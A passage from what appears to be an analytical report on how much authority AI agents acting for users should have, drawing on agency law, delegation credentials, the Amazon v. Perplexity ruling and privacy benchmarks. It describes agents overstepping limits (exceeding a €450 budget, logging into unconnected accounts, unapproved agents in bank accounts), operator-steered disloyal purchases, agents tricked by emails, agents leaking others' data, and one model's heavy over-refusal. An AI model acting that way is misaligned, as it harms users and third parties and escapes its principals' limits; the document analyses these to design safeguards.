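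Agency law also includes apparent authority, which depends on the impression the principal gives to outsiders. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president of operations and a matching business card, a supplier who relies on them may be able to hold the company to a large contract, even if the company never gave that person permission to sign it.

Apparent authority should not be part of the formula. It helps determine who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, but it doesn't make exceeding that authority acceptable. Suppose Ana sets a maximum of €450 and the agent agrees to €480 in a message from her account. The van firm can't know about the maximum. If courts treated software like a human agent, they might well hold Ana to the price, but the agent would still have exceeded its authority. So an agent shouldn't infer what it may do from what other people accept.

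Ana also cannot create apparent authority to act for Ben, because that authority has to come from something Ben, the principal, did. If Ana tells Dina that Ben agrees to sell the sofa, Dina has only Ana's word for it.

### Where software differs from a human agent

According to Riedl and Desai, the two fields agree that nobody can list every permitted and forbidden action in advance. Courts fill the gap with implied authority, while AI developers try to fill it by training models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

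But agency law also relies on penalties. The person who overspends on the courier may have to pay $50. An agent who exceeds their authority may also have to compensate the other side of the deal, because the law treats them as having guaranteed that they were authorised. An AI agent has no money to pay with, and it never agreed to the relationship. The cost has to fall on the user, the operator, the developer or whoever dealt with the agent, and Riedl and Desai don't settle how courts should divide it. Without penalties to deter the agent, a system has to rely more on checks before the agent acts.

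Riedl and Desai think existing online commerce already supplies many of these checks. Sellers verify that a buyer can pay, a credit limit blocks a purchase that is far too large, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. They conclude that current practices "appear robust", which seems too optimistic for a household like Ana's. Such checks can confirm that the joint account contains €450, but not that Ben agreed to spend it on a van. Benning couldn't cancel her order, either. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that the checks are weaker when an agent makes promises or negotiates before it reaches a payment system. All the harm in Matt Robb's keyboard sale happened at that stage.

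Loyalty is another difference. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not secretly profit from the position. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and $450 but buys it for $450 because its operator has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's budget, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

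The intersection rule doesn't prevent this, because it only determines which actions are permitted, and both purchases pass all three tests. Loyalty has to be a separate requirement that the agent pick whichever permitted action is best for the user.

The way operators give instructions makes this harder. Riedl and Desai describe OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which ranks the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Such a ranking lets an operator's preference for one seller override the user's preference for a low price. Under the intersection rule, the operator can only exclude actions. An operator could still exclude the cheaper seller and call it a limit, so users need to be able to see what the operator has excluded and why.

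Riedl and Desai suggest training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law. That exception is too narrow for Ana, because many of her duties to Ben and Carla come from custom or informal promises that a court might not enforce. The agent should apply the intersection first and then be loyal to Ana among the actions that remain.

Third parties also need to know whom an agent is acting for. Computer scientists usually model only the agent and whoever gives it a goal, but agency law includes the third party who deals with the agent. If a human agent conceals that they are acting for someone else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. Riedl and Desai point to bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant might accept a booking from a regular customer's AI agent, but it can't tell that agent from a reseller's bot, and if nobody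 turns up, it may have no one to hold responsible.

They therefore want agents to disclose whom they represent. Ana's agent should tell the van firm that it is an AI agent acting for her and that she has to confirm any price. This also protects Ana, because a firm that knows she has to confirm can't reasonably claim that an unconfirmed price of €480 was binding.

### Recording a grant

Without a way to check, the van firm would have to take the agent's word for all this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it represents and whether that person has permitted the action. The user issues a digital credential that identifies the agent and describes its permissions. The credential carries a cryptographic signature so that a service can detect forgery or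 later changes.

South and colleagues compare two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user can put a card number in the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the budget then holds only if the model follows its instructions and nobody tricks it. Alternatively, the booking service can store the card and enforce the budget itself, so even a confused or manipulated model can't exceed it.

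The service also needs information about the agent's limitations. In another of their examples, an AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can, and gives it a file that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. Everyone overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

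South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens where people let an app see their calendar. Two of its extensions are especially useful for agents. Token Exchange would let the bank distinguish Ana's agent from Ana. Rich Authorization Requests replaces a broad label such as "payments" with a structured description of what the user is permitting. For a bank transfer, this can include the action, the amount and the recipient's account.

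Ana's permission to pay for the van could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Granted by | Ana |
| Granted to | Ana's agent, under its own identifier |
| Action | Make one payment |
| Resource | The joint account |
| Recipient | The van firm's bank account |
| Limit | €450, including fees |
| Purpose | Van hire for the move, with the booking number |
| Condition | Ben has confirmed that van hire counts as a household bill |
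| Expiry | When the payment goes through, or at noon on 28 February |
| Handing on | Not permitted |
| Withdrawal | Ana or Ben, at any time before payment |
| Proof | Ana's signature, and a record of Ben's reply |

The bank can enforce the recipient, the amount and the expiry, but not the purpose, because a payment to the van firm looks the same whether Ana is moving or hiring a van for a festival. The software around the agent has to compare the purpose with the booking. The bank can't check the condition about Ben either.

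Permission to read data needs to specify who may receive it. Shane Mac, a chief executive interviewed by Mint, had given an agent called "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts and connected another, called "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack. He thought this kept his personal and work affairs separate, until an employee warned him that his account balances had appeared in a team chat. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving his money but did not limit where the figures went. As far as his account shows, only the agents' names separated their roles. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and personal use, with services rejecting actions that cross between them.

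Expiry is also less simple for data than for payments. The AI Incident Database lists a report that, after an AI product founder disconnected Instinct's access to Google, it summarised emails it had retained. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) classes the concerns about the assistant as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had confirmed any harm. Withdrawing a token stops an agent from fetching new emails but doesn't delete the copies it already holds, so a grant to read Ana's mailbox should also state what the operator must delete, and when.

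### Handing part of the task to another agent

Ana's agent might start a second agent to compare van prices, and that agent might use a third to read the firms' terms. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from merely splitting up work, because delegation also hands over authority and responsibility. The intersection rule applies again at each step:

second agent's authority = first agent's authority ∩ its part of the task ∩ limits on the second agent

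The second agent therefore can't have more authority than the first, which can't have more than Ana. The agent comparing prices needs the moving date and a list of furniture, but not access to the mailbox or the bank account. The same limit applies when an AI agent delegates to a person. The van driver needs the address and a time, and perhaps a code for the front door, which should stop working after the move.

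When an agent delegates spending to other agents, the user's limit has to apply to their combined spending. Suppose Ana allows €450 in total for moving costs, and her agent starts three others with a limit of €450 each. None of them has a higher limit than the first agent had, but together they can spend €1,350. The first agent has to divide the budget among them, or they all have to draw on one shared total.

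Permission to do something is different from permission to let others do it. Ana may be happy for her agent to pass on the search for quotes but want it to make the payment itself, so the grant above has an entry for handing on tasks. The safest default is that an agent may not hand on anything unless its grant allows it. Ana also can't appoint an agent to approve payments on Ben's behalf. Ben could appoint one himself if the bank permits it, but Ana's agent would then have to verify that an approval really came from Ben's agent. South and colleagues similarly warn that an impostor posing as a hospital's agent could submit fraudulent claims to an insurer.

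Token Exchange can record the earlier agents in a chain, but only for information. Under the standard, a service bases its decision on the token's main entries and the agent currently using it. Whoever issues the next token therefore has to make sure it grants narrower permissions than the last.

Narrower permissions don't stop the task from changing as one agent passes it to another. Ana asks for a cheap way to move her furniture. Her agent tells a second agent to find the cheapest way to get the furniture out of the flat by 1 March, and the second agent hires a clearance firm that takes everything to the dump. The firm's €200 fee is well within the budget, and hiring a firm was permitted at every step.

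Tomašev and colleagues explain such failures with a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions someone carries out without question. Current AI models generally comply unless a request triggers a safety rule, so each agent in a long chain can pass on a slightly distorted request. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. Recognising this depends on the model's judgement, whereas ordinary software can check whether a limit has become narrower. Passing Ana's original words along with every grant would at least give the last agent a chance to notice that she wanted to keep her furniture.

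### A login code in the mailbox

An agent that reads email will eventually find passwords, reset links and one-time login codes. Suppose Ana's agent is trying to end her electricity contract. It enters her email address on the supplier's website, requests a login code, reads the code in her mailbox and uses it to log in to her account.

Ana is entitled to use her electricity account, and ending the contract may be part of moving out. But she connected the agent to three accounts, and this isn't one of them. Her permission to read her mail doesn't extend to every account that confirms her identity by email, which for most people would be nearly all of them. A code emailed by the supplier can confirm only that somebody can read Ana's mail, not that she decided to let the agent in, so the agent should ask her before requesting a code.

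Asking Ana isn't always enough. If Ben once gave her address as the backup for his pension account, a code for that account would arrive in the same mailbox. The agent could then enter the account, but Ana couldn't authorize that because she has no right to open it herself.

Whether the agent may use a login code should depend on which account the code opens. Ana has already given the agent access to the marketplace, so if the marketplace sends a code to her mailbox when the agent signs in, the agent may use it. A ban on all login codes would be too broad because it would block this sign-in. The software around the agent can enforce the rule by keeping a list of the accounts in the agent's grants and blocking it from signing in anywhere else.

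### Two payments from the joint account

The agent now has two payments to make. The van costs €450, and the landlord of Ana's next flat wants a deposit of €900.

| Test | Van, €450 | Deposit, €900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Ana authorise it alone, as far as the bank is concerned? | Yes, it is below €500 | No, it also needs Ben |
| Does it respect her agreement with Ben? | Only if van hire counts as a household bill | Probably not, unless Ben agrees to this payment |
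| Is it part of the task? | Yes, once Ana has confirmed the price | Probably, though she should confirm it |
| Is it within the operator's limit of €2,000? | Yes | Yes |
| Answer | Ask Ben whether van hire counts, then allow | Ask Ben to approve it |

The van payment lies within Ana's power, and the only real doubt is what she and Ben meant by household bills. Once Ben has confirmed to the agent that van hire counts, the grant's condition is satisfied and the agent can pay. (The bank may still refuse to deal with an agent at all, which is a separate problem.)

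Nothing that Ana tells the agent can replace Ben's approval for the deposit. If she says "pay it now", she makes it clearer that the deposit is part of the task, but the agent still needs Ben's approval. If she says that Ben is fine with it, the agent still has to hear that from him. If she promises to pay him back, the payment still requires his consent. Splitting the deposit into two payments wouldn't help either, as with the removal firm's bill.

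If Ben approves the payment, he should know what the money is for. His approval then satisfies the bank and releases Ana from her promise for this one payment. The grant for the deposit needs both their names under "Granted by" and expires as soon as the landlord has been paid.

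## When the user agrees and the account provider does not

Ana has confirmed the price of the van, and Ben has confirmed that van hire counts as a household bill. The bank may still refuse the payment if its terms require a person to log in. It would accept the same €450 payment if Ana entered the details herself, so it objects only to the agent making it. Companies, judges and academics disagree about whether an agent in this position needs the provider's permission as well as the user's.

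### Two rules

For any action a on an account, two facts matter:

user(a) = the user could do a by hand and has authorised the agent to do it

provider(a) = the provider accepts an agent doing a

The user-permission rule lets the agent act when user(a) is true. The dual-permission rule requires both user(a) and provider(a) to be true. Under both rules, the agent must still respect other people's rights, such as Ben's.

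The provider has some control even under the user-permission rule, because its ordinary terms limit what the user may do by hand. If a marketplace bans everyone from selling medicines, Ana's agent can't sell them under either rule. The rules differ only where the provider lets users do something themselves but not through an agent.

| Provider's terms | User-permission rule | Dual-permission rule |
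| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody may do it | forbid | forbid |
| Users may do it by hand or through an agent | allow | allow |
| Users may do it only by hand | allow | forbid |

Ana's approval code, which the bank forbids her to share, is a small example of the last row. A clause that bars agents extends the same restriction to the whole account. Someone could accept the restriction on the code and still reject the general ban, because the code exists to show that Ana is present, and most of what people do in their accounts doesn't depend on their being present.

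### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over the last row concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. The appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes how Comet works. It runs on the user's computer, like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data directly with Amazon.

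Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon detect when a customer was using the Assistant and block it. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

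Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, after indicating it was a close call. She applied the dual-permission rule to hacking law, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The injunction never took effect because courts suspended it during the appeal (Mondaq, 2026). In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls describing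 Chesney's decision as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to agents.

On appeal, Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same court, the Ninth Circuit. Power ran a website that showed users their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it had messages sent to users' friends within Facebook. Power had reason to think that its users' consent was enough, but the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook formally told it to stop. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions likewise counted as Perplexity's own, because Perplexity's servers direct it.

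The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and Smith concluded that the Assistant can't be that "whoever" because it is a tool. On the evidence so far, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but neither amounted to access. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

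The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Smith was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. He found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered a generally worse shopping experience more abstract than the harms courts had recognised in earlier cases.

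On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands and the case goes back to the district court.

### What the ruling left open

The court didn't adopt the user-permission rule, even though the ruling looks like a victory for it. Because the court found that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission. If a company accesses a provider's computers itself, *Power Ventures* still suggests that users' consent is not enough once the provider has objected.

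That could easily happen with a different technical design. An agent may run on its developer's servers and connect to Amazon from there, without using the shopper's computer. The National Law Review lists this among the facts that could change the result, along with the developer controlling the login details and the agent acting without a specific instruction from its user. Shoppers might not notice which design an agent uses, so the design seems a poor way to decide whether they may use agents, although the distinction does follow from a law about who enters a computer.

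The ruling also does not change contract law. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. His reasoning may even make these terms easier to use against them, because if the user is the one accessing the store, the user presumably also breaks any clause against agents.

Smith also declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two older cases about trespass to equipment. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company from using a program that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel lost against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers.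 One customer's agent would rarely cause enough load to support such a claim, but a provider might have a case against a company whose agents visit on behalf of millions of customers.

### Three principles for agent access

Pattison and colleagues published their paper in July, while the March order was still under appeal, and they saw the dual-permission rule emerging in that order. They want the law to move in the opposite direction and propose three principles.

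Under the delegation principle, a user entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Its proponents argue that a delegate exercises the user's entitlement and doesn't need one of its own. They compare an agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking the surrogate would block the patient's own authority.

One objection is that providers can stop customers from sharing accounts with other people, so they should also be able to stop them from sharing with agents. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows a subscription gets something the friend would otherwise have had to buy. They consider an agent more like a browser, because it would never have been a customer.

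The reply works for the software, but less clearly for the company behind it. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of what the shopper sees, and an operator could earn money by steering purchases towards a favoured seller. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent which also collects training data has gone beyond what its user delegated. That seems right, but an account provider could not easily check what happens on the operator's servers.

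Under the transparency principle, agents should identify themselves and the person who authorised them, and providers should disclose what they allow, what they block and why. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without naming that person. Both duties need to take effect at the same time, because providers can currently block an agent that identifies itself more easily than one that imitates a person, so an honest operator would lose customers to a dishonest one.

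The principle of proportional restriction is that providers should limit agents only to address concrete risks. The evidence can come from actual incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for an agent to cause harm. A restriction also has to meet three conditions:

- it is well suited to its aim
- no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim
- its costs don't outweigh its benefits

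Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as reasons for restricting agents. They reject speculation, locking in users' data and protecting a provider from competition. Together, these principles give a conditional rule:

user(a) ∧ (provider(a) ∨ ¬justified(a))

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The term justified(a) is true when the provider has a proportionate reason to refuse. An agent with its user's permission can therefore act unless the provider objects and has a proportionate reason.

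### The providers' case

Banks have some of the best reasons to object. In October 2026, Axios reported that leading US banks had found unapproved agents working inside customers' accounts, sometimes independently of the customers' instructions. Mother Jones, citing that report and one from the Financial Times, writes that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting agents' access to accounts. Many banks allow certain AI tools only limited, read-only access.

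Agents can reach bank accounts indirectly. Meta's Muse, for example, connects to Plaid, a service that shares people's financial data with other apps. Customers can give Plaid their bank login details or approve its access through the bank's portal, although most banks' guidelines require customers to log in themselves. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to know whether an agent is doing what the customer authorised.

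Requiring agents to identify themselves would solve only part of this problem. A signed credential can show the bank that an agent belongs to Ana, but not whether an email has tricked the agent into paying a stranger. A permission limited to one recipient and amount, like Ana's grant for the van, would give more protection. Until banks can verify such permissions, allowing agents to read accounts but not make payments looks proportionate. It is less restrictive than a complete ban, and a mistaken payment can cost a customer a lot of money.

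Server load is a weaker reason for a ban. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. But by Cloudflare's estimate, which covers only websites that use its services, programs that collect training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-authorised agents in 2025. A provider could block those programs and limit how many requests each customer's agent makes.

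Sometimes the scarce resource is people's attention. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages. Volunteer reviewers noticed it, and the site banned it after it identified itself as an AI. It was fairly well behaved, but hundreds of similar agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check their work. Pattison and colleagues accept that Wikipedia's response was compatible with their principles. They would also let support groups and other forums for humans keep agents out.

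Protecting the provider's business model is a more contentious reason to ban agents. Shops and social networks earn money from advertisements that an agent may never display. Pattison and colleagues suggest that this may not justify a ban, since people can legally use ad blockers. The comparison is reasonable, but an agent can also skip the provider's rankings and recommendations, and the provider still has to pay for its servers. Charging agents for access would be less restrictive than excluding them, and some publishers already sell AI companies access to their articles.

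Providers also argue that they own their infrastructure and don't have to help competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no such duty. Pattison and colleagues don't expect existing competition law to open many accounts to agents, which is one reason they want new legislation.

### How a veto affects investment

The choice of rule also affects whether anyone builds useful agents. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat this choice as a question about property. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what she may already do in her account. She can withdraw the permission at any time, and the account remains hers.

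The three parties in their mathematical model are a user, the company that makes the agent, and the provider. Each invests before they bargain over the value of automated account use. The user sets up and monitors tasks, the agent company adapts its software to the site, and the provider pays for infrastructure and fraud prevention. None of them can recover this money later, so a provider with a veto can wait until the others have invested and then demand a larger share. Economists call this hold-up. Users and agent companies who expect it invest less.

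Zhang and Xu divide the value using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Let F be the value that the user and the agent company could produce without the provider's cooperation, for example by running the agent in the user's browser. If the provider can block agents, F is zero. If the user has a protected right to delegate, F is positive, and the shares change as follows:

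- the user and the agent company each gain F/6
- the provider loses F/3

If F is €60, the user and the agent company gain €10 each, and the provider loses €20. F also grows with their investment, which gives them a reason to invest more.

A protected right doesn't solve the problem of safety. The model includes an expected cost from risks such as fraud and privacy leaks:

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

Here, i is the agent company's investment, ρ₀ is the cost if the company invests nothing, and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces that cost. Under the bargaining formula, the agent company receives only a third of the benefit from reducing K, so it spends too little on safety.

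Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A public standard sets a maximum for K, and a provider may not refuse an agent that meets the standard merely because it is automated. The provider may refuse any other agent. With their illustrative parameter values, total welfare is 8.78 when the provider has control, 8.99 when the user has it and 9.86 under certification. The best possible result is 10.90. The paper's table doesn't entirely match its equations, but recalculating welfare from the listed investments gives the same ranking.

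By the formula for K, only about 2% of certification's improvement over provider control comes from lower risk. More than half of the rest comes from the agent company investing almost twice as much, which makes the agent more useful as well as safer. The remainder comes from greater investment by the user and the provider. The model uses a single number for investment in usefulness and in safety, and Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. A real standard might require audit logs and security reviews that don't make the agent any better at shopping. The model shows how a veto can discourage investment, but it isn't good evidence that certification would produce gains of this size.

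Certification is also a conditional rule, but it changes who has the burden of proof. Pattison and colleagues would make the provider justify a refusal, whereas Zhang and Xu would make the agent qualify first. The difference matters most for an agent that nobody has tested. For a bank account, it seems safer to make the agent qualify. For a site that lists second-hand furniture, the provider should probably have to explain its refusal. In either case, someone other than the provider needs to judge whether the agent qualifies or the refusal is justified. Otherwise, the provider could regain its veto by setting a standard that no outside agent can meet.

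### Ana's desk

Ana owns a desk and wants her agent to sell it for €80. The marketplace lets her list furniture, but its terms bar automated software from operating accounts. The agent proposes the call list(desk, €80). Because Ana is the sole owner, the only objection comes from the marketplace.

| | User-permission rule | Dual-permission rule | Conditional rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| list(desk, €80) | Allow, after warning Ana that she may lose her account | Forbid; write the listing for Ana to post | Allow if a law or an independent certifier protects this use; otherwise forbid |
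| Must the agent identify itself? | Not unless asked, but it may not pose as a person | Yes, because the marketplace can't agree to an agent it doesn't know about | Yes, with proof that a user authorised it |
| If the marketplace blocks the agent | Tell Ana, and don't bypass security checks | Stop and tell Ana | Stop and tell Ana, who may appeal |

The warning matters because a provider can close an account whether or not it should. Pattison and colleagues report that a senior figure at X threatened to ban users who experimented with this kind of automated access.

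Under the conditional rule, the agent shouldn't decide whether the marketplace's reason is good enough. Its task is to sell a desk, and a model that can find a reason to ignore one inconvenient clause can do the same with others. The specification should therefore treat a ban as justified until a law, a court or a recognised certifier establishes otherwise.

For now, the dual-permission rule is the better default where the terms clearly bar agents. Ana accepted the terms, so she probably owes the marketplace a duty to follow them, and her agent can't release her from it. This may be unfair to Ana if the marketplace only wants to protect its own shopping assistant, but she can challenge the clause or move to another site. The agent shouldn't break the clause on her behalf without a legal basis.

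Many sites' terms don't mention agents. Forbidding every action on these sites would produce a great many false denies, so Ana's permission should be enough. The agent should identify itself so that the provider has a chance to object.

The specification should record each provider's policy separately, with its source and the date someone last checked it. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on agents' access to platforms. If a bill like this becomes law, the operator can update the entries for the affected providers and leave the rest unchanged.

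The same approach works for the van. If the bank gives agents read-only access, the agent may check that the joint account contains €450, but it may not make the payment. It can fill in a draft with the firm's account number and booking reference, and Ana can log in and pay. She doesn't have to ask Ben again, because he agreed to spend the money on a van and doesn't mind who enters the payment.

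## Data in the user's account that concerns other people

Ana's mailbox is hers, but other people wrote most of what is in it, and much of it describes them. When she connected the mailbox, she let the agent read her mail, but she couldn't decide for everyone who has written to her where that mail may go next.

Suppose Ben emailed Ana his payslip two years ago, when they applied for their present flat together and she sent off the paperwork. It is still in her mailbox. Now a letting agency wants proof of income for the next flat, and the van company wants proof of address before it reserves a parking bay. A payslip shows both, so a search of the mailbox for either will probably find Ben's.

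Marking the payslip "secret" would not help, and marking it "shared" would be worse, because Ben wanted a letting agency to see it two years ago but never wanted a van company to see it.

### Judging the flow instead of the document

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, avoids this problem by judging each movement of information separately. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, list the five parameters of such a flow:

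- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it describes
- the type of information, such as income or a home address
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it moves, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent"

A flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of the context in which people originally shared the information. Tenants tell letting agencies what they earn and patients tell doctors about their symptoms, but nobody expects the agency and the doctor to compare notes. As a rule for an agent, a norm looks like this:

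norm(context, sender, recipient, subject, type, principle) ∈ {allow, forbid, ask}

| | Joint application | Ana's own application | Van company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Renting a flat | Renting a flat | Hiring a van |
| Sender | Ana's agent | Ana's agent | Ana's agent |
| Recipient | Letting agency | Letting agency | Van company |
| Subject | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Type | Income, employer, address | Income, employer, address | Income, employer, address |
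| Principle | An applicant agrees to a check of his income | None, as Ben isn't applying | None, as the company needs only an address |
| Answer | Ask Ben, then allow | Forbid; send Ana's own payslip | Forbid; send a letter with Ana's address |

The two letting-agency columns have the same sender, recipient, subject and type. They differ only in transmission principle, which the agent can't find in the file or in the agency's email address. To work it out, the agent has to know who is applying. If the application is joint, the agent also has to ask Ben for permission again, because he agreed to a different application two years ago.

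Information also flows when the agent opens the payslip. Most agents run on a model in a data centre, so reading the file sends its text to the operator, a recipient Ben surely didn't have in mind when he emailed Ana. A specification that covers only outgoing messages would not cover this flow.

Someone else has to supply the norms that the theory relies on. To get clear norms for a set of test tasks in *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each disclosure three times, as a person who is strict about privacy, as a pragmatist and as someone who hardly cares. They kept an item as protected only if all three judgments were against disclosing it and a language model also confirmed that one of seven privacy laws and regulations ruled the disclosure out. This is a sensible way to find cases that few people would dispute, but an agent also has to handle disputed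 ones.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 disagreed about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for agents. One camp argued that agents work in settings that don't yet have well-defined norms. The other thought the basic idea was sound but wanted a new way of applying it. Both have a point. Renting a flat is an old practice, and most people could fill in the table above without much thought, but the norms are much less clear when an agent summarises a group chat for someone who has left the group. Where no norm exists, the rule should return "ask", and the question should go to the person the information describes.

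### Whether agents follow these norms unaided

If models already respected such norms, nobody would need to write them down. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that they often don't.

Guo and colleagues gave agents office and personal tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In each task, the information the agent needed was stored next to protected information. The instructions never asked for the protected information but could encourage agents to include it, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a background-check record.

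The 12 agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the 936 tasks. The share of tasks in which they leaked something ranged from 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework). The software around the model made a difference, since Opus 5 leaked more often, in 43.6% of tasks, when it ran in OpenClaw. Running every task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. These rates are too high to serve as estimates for everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

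On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This pattern is what one would expect if they recognised information that looks sensitive without working out who should receive it. An agent that works this way might protect Ben's payslip fairly well, but it would do poorly with Carla's travel dates.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 slightly older agents on 117 scenarios, which were also found by searching for situations that made other models leak. On average, the agents included everything the recipient needed in 68.8% of scenarios and leaked in 67.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful, at 96.6%, and leaked the most, at 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything needed in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in only 13.7%, so an agent can be both useful and discreet. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%,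 but it refused 41.9% of the scenarios and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

One of their examples is debatable. A user told Opus 4.7 that Nora had asked for a status update, and instructed it to check the to-do list and message her what remained. It sent her all 12 items, including ones involving a vet, a dry-cleaner and an outside contact. The agent arguably did what it was told, so the problem is as much vague instructions as privacy.

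Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether protecting privacy makes an agent less useful. Fu and colleagues tested nine models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, on simulated office tasks. The most discreet, DeepSeek-R1, disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% of cases but conveyed only 53% of the essential information. Grok-3 conveyed 95% but disclosed something sensitive in half the cases. Models that conveyed more of the essential information also tended to disclose sensitive information more often. But when Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing, leaks in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while usefulness rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The likely explanation is that considering the recipient helps a model include what that person needs, while general caution makes it withhold information indiscriminately.

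They also tried using a second model to remove sensitive items from finished drafts. This filter reduced leaks from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but usefulness fell to 22.5% because the filter had no information about the task and deleted things the recipient needed.

An operator should include a good instruction, because it helps a lot and has little downside. Even with one, the agent still leaks data in roughly one of every six attempts on these hard cases. That rate is too high to protect a payslip without a check outside the model.

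### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control is such a check. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it from older work in computer security. For privacy it takes three steps:

1. The system labels each piece of data with the set of people who may read it.
2. When the agent combines data, the system gives the result the intersection of those sets. A person may read the result only if they may read every source.
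3. Before the agent sends anything, the system compares the recipients with the label and blocks the message unless every recipient is in the set.

If S(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, and R is the set of recipients, then for a text z made from three sources:

S(z) = S(x₁) ∩ S(x₂) ∩ S(x₃)

send z only if R ⊆ S(z)

Suppose Ana asks her agent to send Ben and Carla an update on the move, and the agent consults three sources.

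| Source | Who may read it | Who may read a text made from all sources so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture list | Ana, Ben, Carla, van company | Ana, Ben, Carla, van company |
| Landlord's email about the keys | Ana, Ben, Carla, landlord | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Joint bank statement | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |

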